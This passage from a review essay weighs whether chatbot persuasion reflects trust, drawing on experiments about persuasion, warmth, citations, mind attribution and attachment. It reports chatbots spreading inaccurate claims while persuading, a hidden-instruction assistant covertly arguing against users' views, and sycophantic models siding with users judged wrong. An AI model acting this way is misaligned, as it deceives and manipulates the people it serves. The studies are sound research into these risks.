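Many of these claims were false. An automated check, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to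 have caused the persuasion, because a model told to make things up produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to supply many facts runs short of true ones.

### Experts, speed and the number of claims

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose which political issues to argue about, had about eight paid hours to research them and could win £1,000. The models still shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

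The models also changed what people did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and one with a model by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. Five to ten months after the political conversations, however, the models' effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the charity experiment the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving. Still, chatbots change both beliefs and conduct, at least for a while, so the first step of the argument from persuasion is secure.

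To find out why the models won, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one group of them to replies of roughly human length and speed. The models normally wrote about 294 words almost at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, the models' conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and the models did no better than debaters who had returned for a second round after eight hours of coaching.

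Slowing the models down lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much, and the slower models seemed more human. Warmth may have contributed something to persuasion, since participants did feel less understood, but the human persuaders' results are also evidence against a large role for rapport. Most persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than those in which they relied on facts.

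These results are also hard to use as evidence of trust in chatbots because the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Participants who warmed to their partner may have thought it was human, and in that case we can infer little from their warmth about how they would regard something they knew to be a chatbot.

### Persuasion by a familiar chatbot

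Affection for a chatbot may also take more than one conversation to develop. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. Participants first used the service for four weeks on tasks such as planning trips, and their average trust in it rose slightly over that time, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

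For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The assistant was told to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant for those eight weeks and then, as part of the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

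The eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as an imaginary vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted that vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by 1, too little to distinguish from zero.

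If people were persuaded mainly because they knew and trusted a chatbot, the assistant they had used for three months should have had an advantage over one they met in a survey. But the assistant also had far fewer chances to argue. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it do so. When it did, it typically wrote 54 words about the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and a hidden instruction to present social media favourably moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. The same assistant could therefore persuade people much more effectively when they were discussing the topic with it.

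Participants' opinions of the chatbots also fit poorly with the idea that people are persuaded because they like the chatbot. They rated the chatbot that changed their minds, the one in the open conversation, as far more biased and far more intent on persuading them than a chatbot that discussed an unrelated topic. People can still trust the intentions of a speaker they see as biased, since a fundraiser for a children's hospital is biased and may be sincere. But people who notice that a speaker is pushing a conclusion have a reason to be on their guard, and the effect here was still large.

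Velez and colleagues compared people who trusted the service before the hidden campaign began with people who did not. The campaign's effect was 0.060 standard deviations among those who trusted the service and 0.021 among the rest, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The campaign had so little effect overall that the comparison cannot show whether trust played a role.

### Whether trust carries the effect

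An experiment on whether trust persuades people has to measure both their trust and whether they change their minds. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) did this in *Personalized to Persuade*, using 407 people and an invented story about a city threatened by floods. In the story, experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

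Every participant received the same arguments, but the assistant came in four versions. One was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. Another used contextualization, explaining the arguments with analogies from the participant's own work, studies or hobbies. A third did both, and the plain version did neither. The plain version was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only contextualization reduced the assistant's effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points, while the version that combined them did about as well as the plain one.

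The assistant's style had no detectable effect on what participants decided. With each version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking with the assistant. Yazan and colleagues call this reliance, because these participants followed the assistant's advice over the experts'. That is a striking amount of deference to a chatbot after one short conversation, though participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly.

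Yazan and colleagues then tested whether warmth or contextualization worked through trust, meaning that the style changed how much people trusted the assistant, and that trust in turn changed what they thought or decided. This indirect effect was close to zero for both styles, on both confidence and decisions, because neither style changed trust significantly. Participants had rated even the neutral assistants as fairly warm, so emojis and praise may have had little to add. The result shows that these styles did not persuade people by raising their trust, but because trust hardly changed in the experiment, it cannot show what would happen if trust did change.

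Trust was linked to being persuaded, but in an unexpected way. Yazan and colleagues measured competent trust and emotional trust, which are close to what other psychologists call cognitive trust and affective trust. Participants with higher competent trust moved further away from the experts. But among participants with equal competent trust, those with higher emotional trust moved less. Competent trust predicted which decision people made, while emotional trust did not.

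The argument from persuasion would lead us to expect the opposite, because emotional trust is the closest thing in this experiment to an affective commitment. Two problems limit what we can conclude from this. People who scored high on one kind of trust usually scored high on the other, which makes it hard to separate their effects reliably. Participants also answered the trust questions after making their final decision, so persuasion may have produced the trust, if people rated the assistant as competent because it had just convinced them.

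Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, found a different mismatch between trust and behaviour. They had 360 people each talk with one of eight chatbots that asked for charity donations. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants who talked with a pessimistic chatbot rated it as less trustworthy and less competent and felt worse afterwards, but they tended to donate more.

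Genç and colleagues found that participants who reported more trust in the chatbot were more likely to donate, even though the pessimistic chatbot lowered trust and, if anything, raised donations. Both findings can be true because they come from different comparisons. Participants were randomly assigned a pessimistic or an optimistic chatbot, so a difference between those groups shows the effect of the chatbot's tone. A difference between individuals may reflect what they were like beforehand. A generous person may give more and also think better of anyone who asks on behalf of a good cause, in which case her trust did not cause her gift. If pessimism did raise donations, it must have done so in some way other than by increasing trust, perhaps by making people feel bad enough to want to help. However, the difference in donations was only a tendency, and the eight personalities overall had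 no clear effect on people's decisions.

### Advice from advisers whom people trust less

Research on moral advice gives the clearest evidence that being persuaded by an AI doesn't necessarily show trust in it. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants revised their judgements on the advice of AI advisers they trusted less. The AI's advice was especially effective when it appealed to duties rather than to the best overall outcome.

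Landes and colleagues studied this gap more closely using everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then discovers he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote advice for each side of six such dilemmas. The researchers told some of their 189 participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, at about 58 points to ChatGPT's 51. The advice moved their judgements in the direction it recommended, and which adviser they thought had written it made no detectable difference.

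A gap of 7 points in reliability is small, so the researchers created a much larger one in a second experiment. They had 490 people try out a chatbot called AdviceAI before reading its advice on a dilemma. The chatbot gave half of them sensible answers and the rest nonsense, such as recommending daily interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. The participants who saw the nonsense trusted the chatbot far less. But when they then read a sensible piece of advice under its name, the advice changed their judgements about as much as it changed those of people who had seen only sensible answers.

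In a doctoral dissertation by Wolff, AI advice was as persuasive as human advice across twenty everyday dilemmas, whether it favoured the selfish choice or the altruistic one.

Everett and colleagues point out that some researchers measure trust by whether people revise their judgements after advice, while others call such revision persuasion and not trust. By the first measure, the participants in all these experiments trusted the chatbot, whatever they wrote on a questionnaire. But that conclusion is true by definition, and it doesn't show whether they felt the optimism about another's goodwill that Jones had in mind.

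The moral experiments do not fully test that optimism. AdviceAI's bad answers gave people reason to think it incompetent, but no particular reason to think it had bad intentions towards them. A closer test would make people doubt a chatbot's intentions but not its competence, for example by telling them that a laptop dealer had paid for the advice. If the advice then became much less persuasive, that would suggest that beliefs about the chatbot's intentions matter after all.

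### Accepting facts and taking a chatbot's word

A simpler explanation of chatbot persuasion is that people respond to what a chatbot tells them, and their feelings about the chatbot itself matter little. Landes and colleagues give the example of a woman whose friend talks her out of buying an expensive mountain bike. The friend knows nothing about her taste in bikes but reminds her that she only wants to ride five flat miles to work. She can see for herself that this is a good reason, and it would be just as good coming from someone she disliked.

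But a listener who can't check a fact has only the chatbot's word for it. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman caring for her father that his dizziness might come from standing up too quickly after taking his blood pressure tablet. If she remembers that he is usually dizzy when he gets out of his chair, she has some evidence of her own. If it adds that this happens to one patient in ten, she has no such evidence for the figure. The participants in the political experiments mostly couldn't check what they were told either. They met dozens of claims in about a quarter of an hour. In their experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' sense of whether their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

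Persuasion by facts involves relying on the chatbot, but Landes and colleagues found that people may rely on it even when it offers no facts. In their third experiment, 663 people read a recommendation to take the selfish option in a dilemma. Each person saw it with good reasons, with only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, or with absurd reasons, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel unappreciated if it sold for only $200. The recommendation with only a restatement was as persuasive as the one with good reasons, while the absurd reasons pushed people about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot's advice case by case, as long as the advice seems good enough.

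This seems to conflict with the political experiments, in which more information meant more persuasion. The type of question may explain the difference. A short dilemma already contains all the relevant facts, so a reader who sees reasons for selling to the higher bidder learns little she couldn't have worked out herself. But few people know much about the cost or likely effects of a government policy, so a chatbot can tell them a great deal. In the laptop case, at least, the restatement of the dilemma also wasn't perfectly neutral, because it ended with the higher offer and may have drawn attention to the money.

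Relying on a chatbot's word in this way is not necessarily affective trust. Someone who holds Jones's view could say that it is, since optimism discourages suspicious inferences and the participants did not infer that the chatbot was misleading them. But people can fail to suspect a speaker without feeling optimistic about its goodwill, perhaps because they are in a hurry, have little at stake, or assume that researchers would not give them a source full of errors. Passengers similarly accept the times on a departure board without feeling anything towards the board.

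Someone who believes an adviser means well should look for an innocent explanation when something goes wrong, while someone who merely had no suspicions has no such reason to make excuses. The participants who read absurd reasons made no excuses for AdviceAI, even though all of them had seen it give good advice a few minutes earlier. A milder mistake would have been more informative, since even people who trusted AdviceAI would find it hard to excuse talk of sentient laptops. Still, the participants' reaction looks more like that of people who accept advice until they notice a problem than of people who believe the adviser means well.

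The argument from persuasion therefore fails at its second step, because the experiments provide little evidence that affection makes chatbots persuasive. A chatbot can change people's minds even when they think it is biased, when it has just given them ridiculous advice, or when it makes no effort to be warm. So if someone changes her mind after talking to a chatbot, that is weak evidence of how she feels about it. For example, a woman who has chatted with the same program every evening for a year might be truly fond of it, yet revise her view of basic income purely because of the figures it gave her.

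## Features of conversation that raise or lower trust

A warm or human-like manner might raise trust in a chatbot even if it does little to change minds, since people can trust a speaker and still disagree. Several groups of researchers have varied how a chatbot talks and measured trust in different ways. Some ask people how credible a message is, some ask how honest or competent the chatbot seems, and others observe whether people will risk anything on the chatbot. A feature of conversation can affect one of these measures without affecting the others.

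### Conversational delivery

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Those who got the more conversational version trusted it more. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that one of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

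Liao and Sundar explain the result by what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. A conversational style makes people less likely to apply it. If they are right, the participants had one less reason to doubt the assistant but may not have come to believe that it cared about them.

The experiment also compared four conditions: no means of checking the answers, a small warning icon, an optional button for checking them, and a button that participants had to click before they could continue. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked, so the icon alone was not enough to lower it. Those who clicked by choice may have been more suspicious from the start. The compulsory button avoids this problem because even trusting participants had to click it.

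In the experiments in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, participants found information more credible when it was presented as a conversation, even though they only watched or listened to what seemed to be someone else's exchanges. Social presence, the sense that someone is there, helped explain the effect.

But in one experiment, presenting health claims as a chatbot conversation made only the false ones more believable. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reports how 405 Polish-speaking participants rated the credibility of four short health texts, two true and two false, from 1 to 5. Each person saw all four as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum discussion. True texts scored about the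 same in every format. The false ones, such as a claim that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medicine, averaged 2.17 as an article and 2.56 as a ChatGPT conversation, so participants still doubted them in the chatbot format, but less.

False claims scored even higher on the forum, at 2.83, so the effect may have little to do with AI. But the forum posts appeared under a username that suggested medical expertise, which makes it hard to be sure. People who often used language models rated the ChatGPT texts much as other people did.

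### Voice, first person and human-like design

Speech seems to raise trust in what a chatbot tells people. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 use a mock language model. It answered in text alone or in text with speech, and referred to itself as "I" or as "the system". Participants rated the system as more human-like and its information as more accurate when speech was added. The word "I" also raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but in only one of the contexts tested. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) later varied the same cues with 1,530 adults in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, were less inclined than older people to see the system as human-like.

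*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) found no general increase in trust from human-like design. In the experiment, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States each talked to one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot, assigned at random. One version had human-like design features, including a first name, a human emoji, informal language and reply times that varied as a person's would. Another was sociable, with empathy, warmth and follow-up questions. The third combined the two, and the fourth had neither. All participants knew they were talking to a language model, and the conversations were about everyday subjects.

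Participants then played a trust game with real rewards. In such games, a player gives some of her points to a partner, the amount grows, and she comes out ahead only if the partner returns more than she gave. Participants rated the version with both sets of features 0.39 points more human than the plain one on a five-point scale, but they entrusted almost exactly the same number of game points to both. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation or more. The human-like version did lead people to write more.

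Human-like cues may raise trust in some countries and lower it in others, which the average does not show. In Brazil, participants reported more trust in the more human-like versions. In Japan, the version with a human-like design but no added warmth lowered reported trust. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

To explain why trust did not rise, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that participants saw the human-like chatbot as no more competent than the plain one and no closer to sharing their goals. The topic of conversation may also matter, since Liao and Sundar's participants had to judge medical claims, whereas someone chatting about food has few claims to judge. A human manner might therefore make information easier to believe without making people more willing to entrust something of their own to the chatbot.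 Entrusting something to a chatbot is closer than believing it to what Mayer and colleagues mean by trust, since it involves a willingness to be vulnerable.

### Warmth

Empathy and warmth did not change trust in the cross-national experiment, and neither warmth nor personal analogies raised it in the flood-budget experiment by Yazan and colleagues. The plain chatbot in both experiments was already polite, so the results do not show how people would react to a curt or hostile one.

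Warmth can still cause harm if warmer chatbots give people worse answers and people do not notice. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmer chatbots give worse answers. They rewrote language models' replies from real conversations with people in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They asked each model factual and medical questions before and after this training.

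Training chatbots for warmth raised their chance of giving a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, from original rates of 4% to 35%. On medical questions the increase was 8.6 points. The gap between the warm and original versions was 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

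*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested whether any retraining would have made the models less reliable. The researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept nearly all of their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply made them less capable. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also reduced reliability, but the effect was weaker and less consistent.

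This experiment is relevant to whether the warm versions deserve trust, but it does not show that people trusted them more, because it tested only the models and not their users. If the chatbot in the daughter's case had been trained this way, it would have been most likely to mislead her when she wrote that she was miserable or when she suggested a wrong answer herself.

### Agreement with the user

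Agreement has a clearer effect on trust than warmth does. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 online forum posts where members had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time.

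In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The chatbot had instructions to treat the person's behaviour as justified in half of the conversations and as unjustified in the other half. Participants then answered Malle and Ullman's questionnaire on performance trust and moral trust. Those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot rated it 8% higher on performance trust and 9% higher on moral trust, and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also became more certain that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

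These figures compare an agreeable chatbot with a critical one; the experiment had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The agreeable chatbot may have gained trust, or the critical one may have lost it by telling people they had behaved badly. If the daughter quarrels with her brother over who should look after their father and a chatbot tells her she was unreasonable, she may trust it less because she thinks it misjudged her.

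The moral part of the questionnaire is especially relevant to agent-centred accounts. Its items, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list in an earlier version of the paper, include "is genuine" and "has goodwill". Someone who sincerely rates a chatbot highly for goodwill credits it with a quality that Baier thinks trust involves. But the published result combines six items, including truthfulness and integrity, so it does not show that goodwill ratings went up.

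Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". These words suggest that they saw it more as an impartial judge who agreed with them than as a friend who always took their side. If so, agreement may raise trust because people mistake it for a fair assessment, without making them feel that the chatbot likes them.

Another experiment, with 801 people, varied whether a reply was presented as written by a person or a machine. Participants trusted identical replies more when they believed a person had written them. This belief raised moral trust by 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 7, and performance trust by 0.56. Many people therefore seem to hold back some moral trust from machines, as an agent-centred philosopher would recommend. But sycophantic replies distorted participants' judgement of the conflict about as much when they believed a machine had written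 them, so holding back trust did not protect them.

The style of a reply mattered less to trust than its content. In an experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues compared friendly and neutral wordings of the same advice. A friendly tone had no reliable effect of its own on trust, although agreement made less difference to moral trust when the wording was friendly. People who want to know whether a chatbot is gaining their trust unfairly might learn more from how often it agrees with them than from how friendly it sounds.

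### Expressed confidence and citations

A chatbot can make people more careful by expressing uncertainty. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were also more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes.

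The same doubts phrased impersonally, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect than the first-person version, and that effect could have arisen by chance. This complicates the usual worry about chatbots that say "I". In the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, first-person speech sometimes made information seem more accurate. Here it made a warning more effective, perhaps because "I'm not sure" casts doubt on the source of the answer, while "it's not clear" can sound like a remark about the state of medical knowledge.

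Citations seem to raise trust in a chatbot's answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers with citations more, even when the citations were randomly chosen and unrelated to the answer. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less, but they may have opened them because they already had doubts, as with Liao and Sundar's optional button. Citations do not raise trust on every subject, and they may make little difference on politically controversial questions.

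The random citations are a good example of people trusting an answer more than they have reason to. A citation is useful because a reader can look it up, but most of its effect on trust seems to come before anyone does. The daughter might feel safer with an answer that cites a medical journal article and never learn that the article is about something else.

### Seeing a mind in the chatbot

Human-like cues might raise trust by leading people to think that a chatbot has a mind. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) supports the first part of this idea. Its 470 participants watched a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models.

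Whether believing that a chatbot has a mind increases trust depends on which mental capacities people attribute to it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate how conscious ChatGPT was and how much it had each of 20 mental capacities. Ten concerned intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's choice. The advice came from earlier participants and was right only 62% of the time.

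People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often. Those who credited it with more experience took its advice slightly less often, and there was strong evidence against a positive link between thinking it conscious and taking its advice. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect something with feelings to be less dependable on matters of fact. The study measured participants' existing beliefs without changing them, so other differences between people could explain these patterns.

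Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious reported trusting its advice more in general, even though they were no more likely to take it. Someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious may be more willing to say they "trust" it, because the word describes relations between people, and still check a population figure as carefully as anyone else. The result might be different for advice about a marriage or a bereavement, where a capacity for feeling could seem more useful than a good memory.

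It is also unclear how much people think about whether chatbots are conscious unless asked. In Colombatto and colleagues' study, 43% of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness. In a separate survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, which used a different scale, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 75% rated their chatbot as conscious. But when the same participants explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, morality or warmth. They wrote about how well the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied.

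### Masotti's explanation: emotional displays

Masotti attributes misplaced trust in machines to the emotional displays they produce. In people, signs of compassion or guilt are evidence of trustworthiness. A nurse who is visibly moved by a patient's pain is likely to try to relieve it, and a friend who looks guilty after breaking a promise probably knows she did wrong and will try to make up for it. People can fake these signs, but the signs usually come from an emotion that also affects how the person behaves.

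Masotti argues that the same displays do not indicate trustworthiness in a machine. A chatbot can apologize only because its training made apologetic replies likely. If the apology doesn't come from guilt, the user lacks the usual reason to expect better conduct next time. But she may still respond as she would to a person, because she has learned all her life to read these signs in people.

Emotional displays may be poor evidence that a machine is trustworthy, and they may also cause people to trust it. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer positive intent, and they found that training models to produce warmer output made them less accurate. A kind tone in those models was therefore associated with more mistakes, rather than merely uninformative about accuracy.

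A developer could in principle make the displays more informative by training a chatbot to apologise only when it had found and corrected an error. Users could then learn that an apology meant a better answer. The apology would be evidence of reliability, but not of guilt or goodwill. Masotti's first claim therefore holds most firmly on agent-centred accounts, where a reliable machine with no goodwill is still not trustworthy.

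The evidence for the second claim is weak. Adding warmth and empathy did not raise average trust in the cross-national experiment, and participants who credited ChatGPT with more subjective experience, including guilt, took its advice slightly less often. Neither result refutes Masotti. General friendliness differs from compassion for someone in trouble, and people chatting about everyday subjects have little need for compassion. None of these experiments had a chatbot express guilt after letting someone down. A fair test would have the chatbot make the same mistake and correction with every participant, and vary only whether it expressed remorse.

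### Heersmink's explanation: a quasi-other and a smooth exchange

Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024) argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that users can experience a chatbot as a "quasi-other", as if it were another party to the conversation. They add that using a chatbot can become so smooth that the user stops noticing the tool and attends only to the task. The answers are easy to understand, while the training data and computation behind them stay hidden. In some users, these experiences produce trust that the chatbot's accuracy does not warrant.

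The experiments confirm that many people experience chatbots as a quasi-other. In the ten-country survey, almost 68% of participants found the chatbot at least somewhat human-like after about four minutes. It is less certain whether this experience leads to trust. Liao and Sundar's results suggest that it does, since a conversational style made people less inclined to think of the assistant as a mere machine. The role of social presence also suggests this. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made a chatbot seem more human and found no general increase in trust. Heersmink and colleagues make their claim only about some users, so it could still hold despite that result, but they would then need to specify which users are at risk.

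Experiencing the chatbot as another party may also conflict with being absorbed in a task, because an absorbed user has stopped noticing the chatbot. Some human-like features also make an exchange less smooth. The varied reply times in the cross-national experiment, for example, may have made the chatbot seem more human but slower to use. This cannot fully explain why trust did not rise, because the version with a sociable manner and consistently quick replies earned no more trust either.

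Some indirect evidence suggests that smooth conversation raises trust. When people explained what made a chatbot seem human or not, they mentioned the flow of conversation most often, and clicking a button to verify an answer interrupts the exchange and lowers trust. But the button also shows people whether the answer has any support, which could give them good reason to trust it less. Researchers could separate the effect of the interruption from that of the information by comparing this button with one that interrupts people for just as long but gives no information. The Polish study suggests that smooth interaction is not necessary, because its participants found false claims more credible in a chatbot format even though they only looked at still pictures of a conversation they had not taken part in.

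If smoothness does produce trust, it could do so without the user thinking about the chatbot's intentions. The daughter might have stopped checking the leaflets because the answers were quick, clear and easy to act on, and because getting up to find the box interrupted her evening. A warm tone would then have mattered only to the extent that it made the exchange easier.

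## Emotional attachment to chatbots and how it differs from trust

Most experiments on conversational style last only minutes, which is too short for people to grow fond of a chatbot. The daughter has used hers for months. Suppose she now looks forward to their evening chat, turns to the chatbot first when her father has had a bad day, and feels low when the service is down. Psychologists would call these signs of attachment, the kind of emotional bond people have with parents and partners. Attachment differs from the feeling that affective accounts of trust describe, because people can be attached to someone they do not trust.

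### The four markers of attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between young children and their caregivers. His definition of attachment, which *AI in Psychotherapy* dates to 1969, has four markers: an attached person seeks closeness to someone, feels distress when they are separated, feels safe in the other's presence (a "safe haven"), and can explore alone with the other's support (a "secure base"). A toddler at a playground shows all four if he stays near his mother at first, cries when she walks off, runs to her when he grazes his knee, and climbs higher while she is watching.

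People form attachments to particular individuals, not just to whoever can do a job. In the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, Lakhan (2026) separates dependence on what an AI system can do from reliance on the continuity of one relationship. An equally accurate service should suit the daughter just as well if she depends only on her chatbot's abilities, but it may feel like a stranger if she is attached to the chatbot.

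Attachment and trust can each exist without the other. A woman may love her brother and miss him when he is away, but hide her bank card when he visits because he gambles. She may also trust a surgeon with her life without being attached to him. If the surgeon retired before her operation, she would not grieve, but she would want someone equally good to replace him.

Some signs of attachment are closer to trust than others. A person who turns to someone for comfort usually expects a kind reception, and one who takes risks because help is near is counting on that help. Missing someone involves no such expectation, since a person can miss a brother who gambles without trusting him. Finding that users feel safe with a chatbot would therefore be better evidence of trust than finding that they are sad to lose it.

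### Adjusting how far a chatbot seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a trial long enough for some attachment to form. They wanted to vary, in small, regular steps, how much a chatbot sought a relationship, as a drug trial varies a dose. Written instructions don't work well for this, partly because a user can override them by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

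They used a steering vector instead. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers. The researchers trained another list, *v*, and added it to the model's own numbers, *h*, at an intermediate layer, so that the next layer received *h* + λ*v*. The multiplier λ sets how much of *v* is added. To find *v*, they used about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

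With λ at +1, the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have its own experiences and showed interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 the underlying model, Llama 3.1, behaved as usual. In a preliminary study with 297 people, participants rated the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ increased, and its replies stayed coherent.

For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. They randomly assigned each person a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants talked with their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated UK policy. Half of all participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered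 another survey after a month without contact.

The table gives the average difference, in points out of 100, between the versions with a positive λ and those with a negative λ.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
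| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

On average, participants saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, whichever way the researchers had steered it. But the shift towards "friend" was among the largest effects in the trial. It appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same size.

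Liking and attachment changed differently over the month. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because the relationship-seeking versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week for every version, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Participants also felt less understood each week, with a faster decline for the relationship-seeking versions.

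Engagement, attachment, friend ratings and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already approaching the dose that produced the most attachment.

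### Sadness at the end, and the choice to say goodbye

Separation distress was the main measure of attachment in the trial. Each week, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." People can agree with that simply because something they enjoy or are paid for is ending. The trial paid participants, 93% said they had enjoyed it, and most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when it was about to end. This could explain why distress rose for everyone, but not why it was higher for the relationship-seeking versions, since all participants had the same pay and final week.

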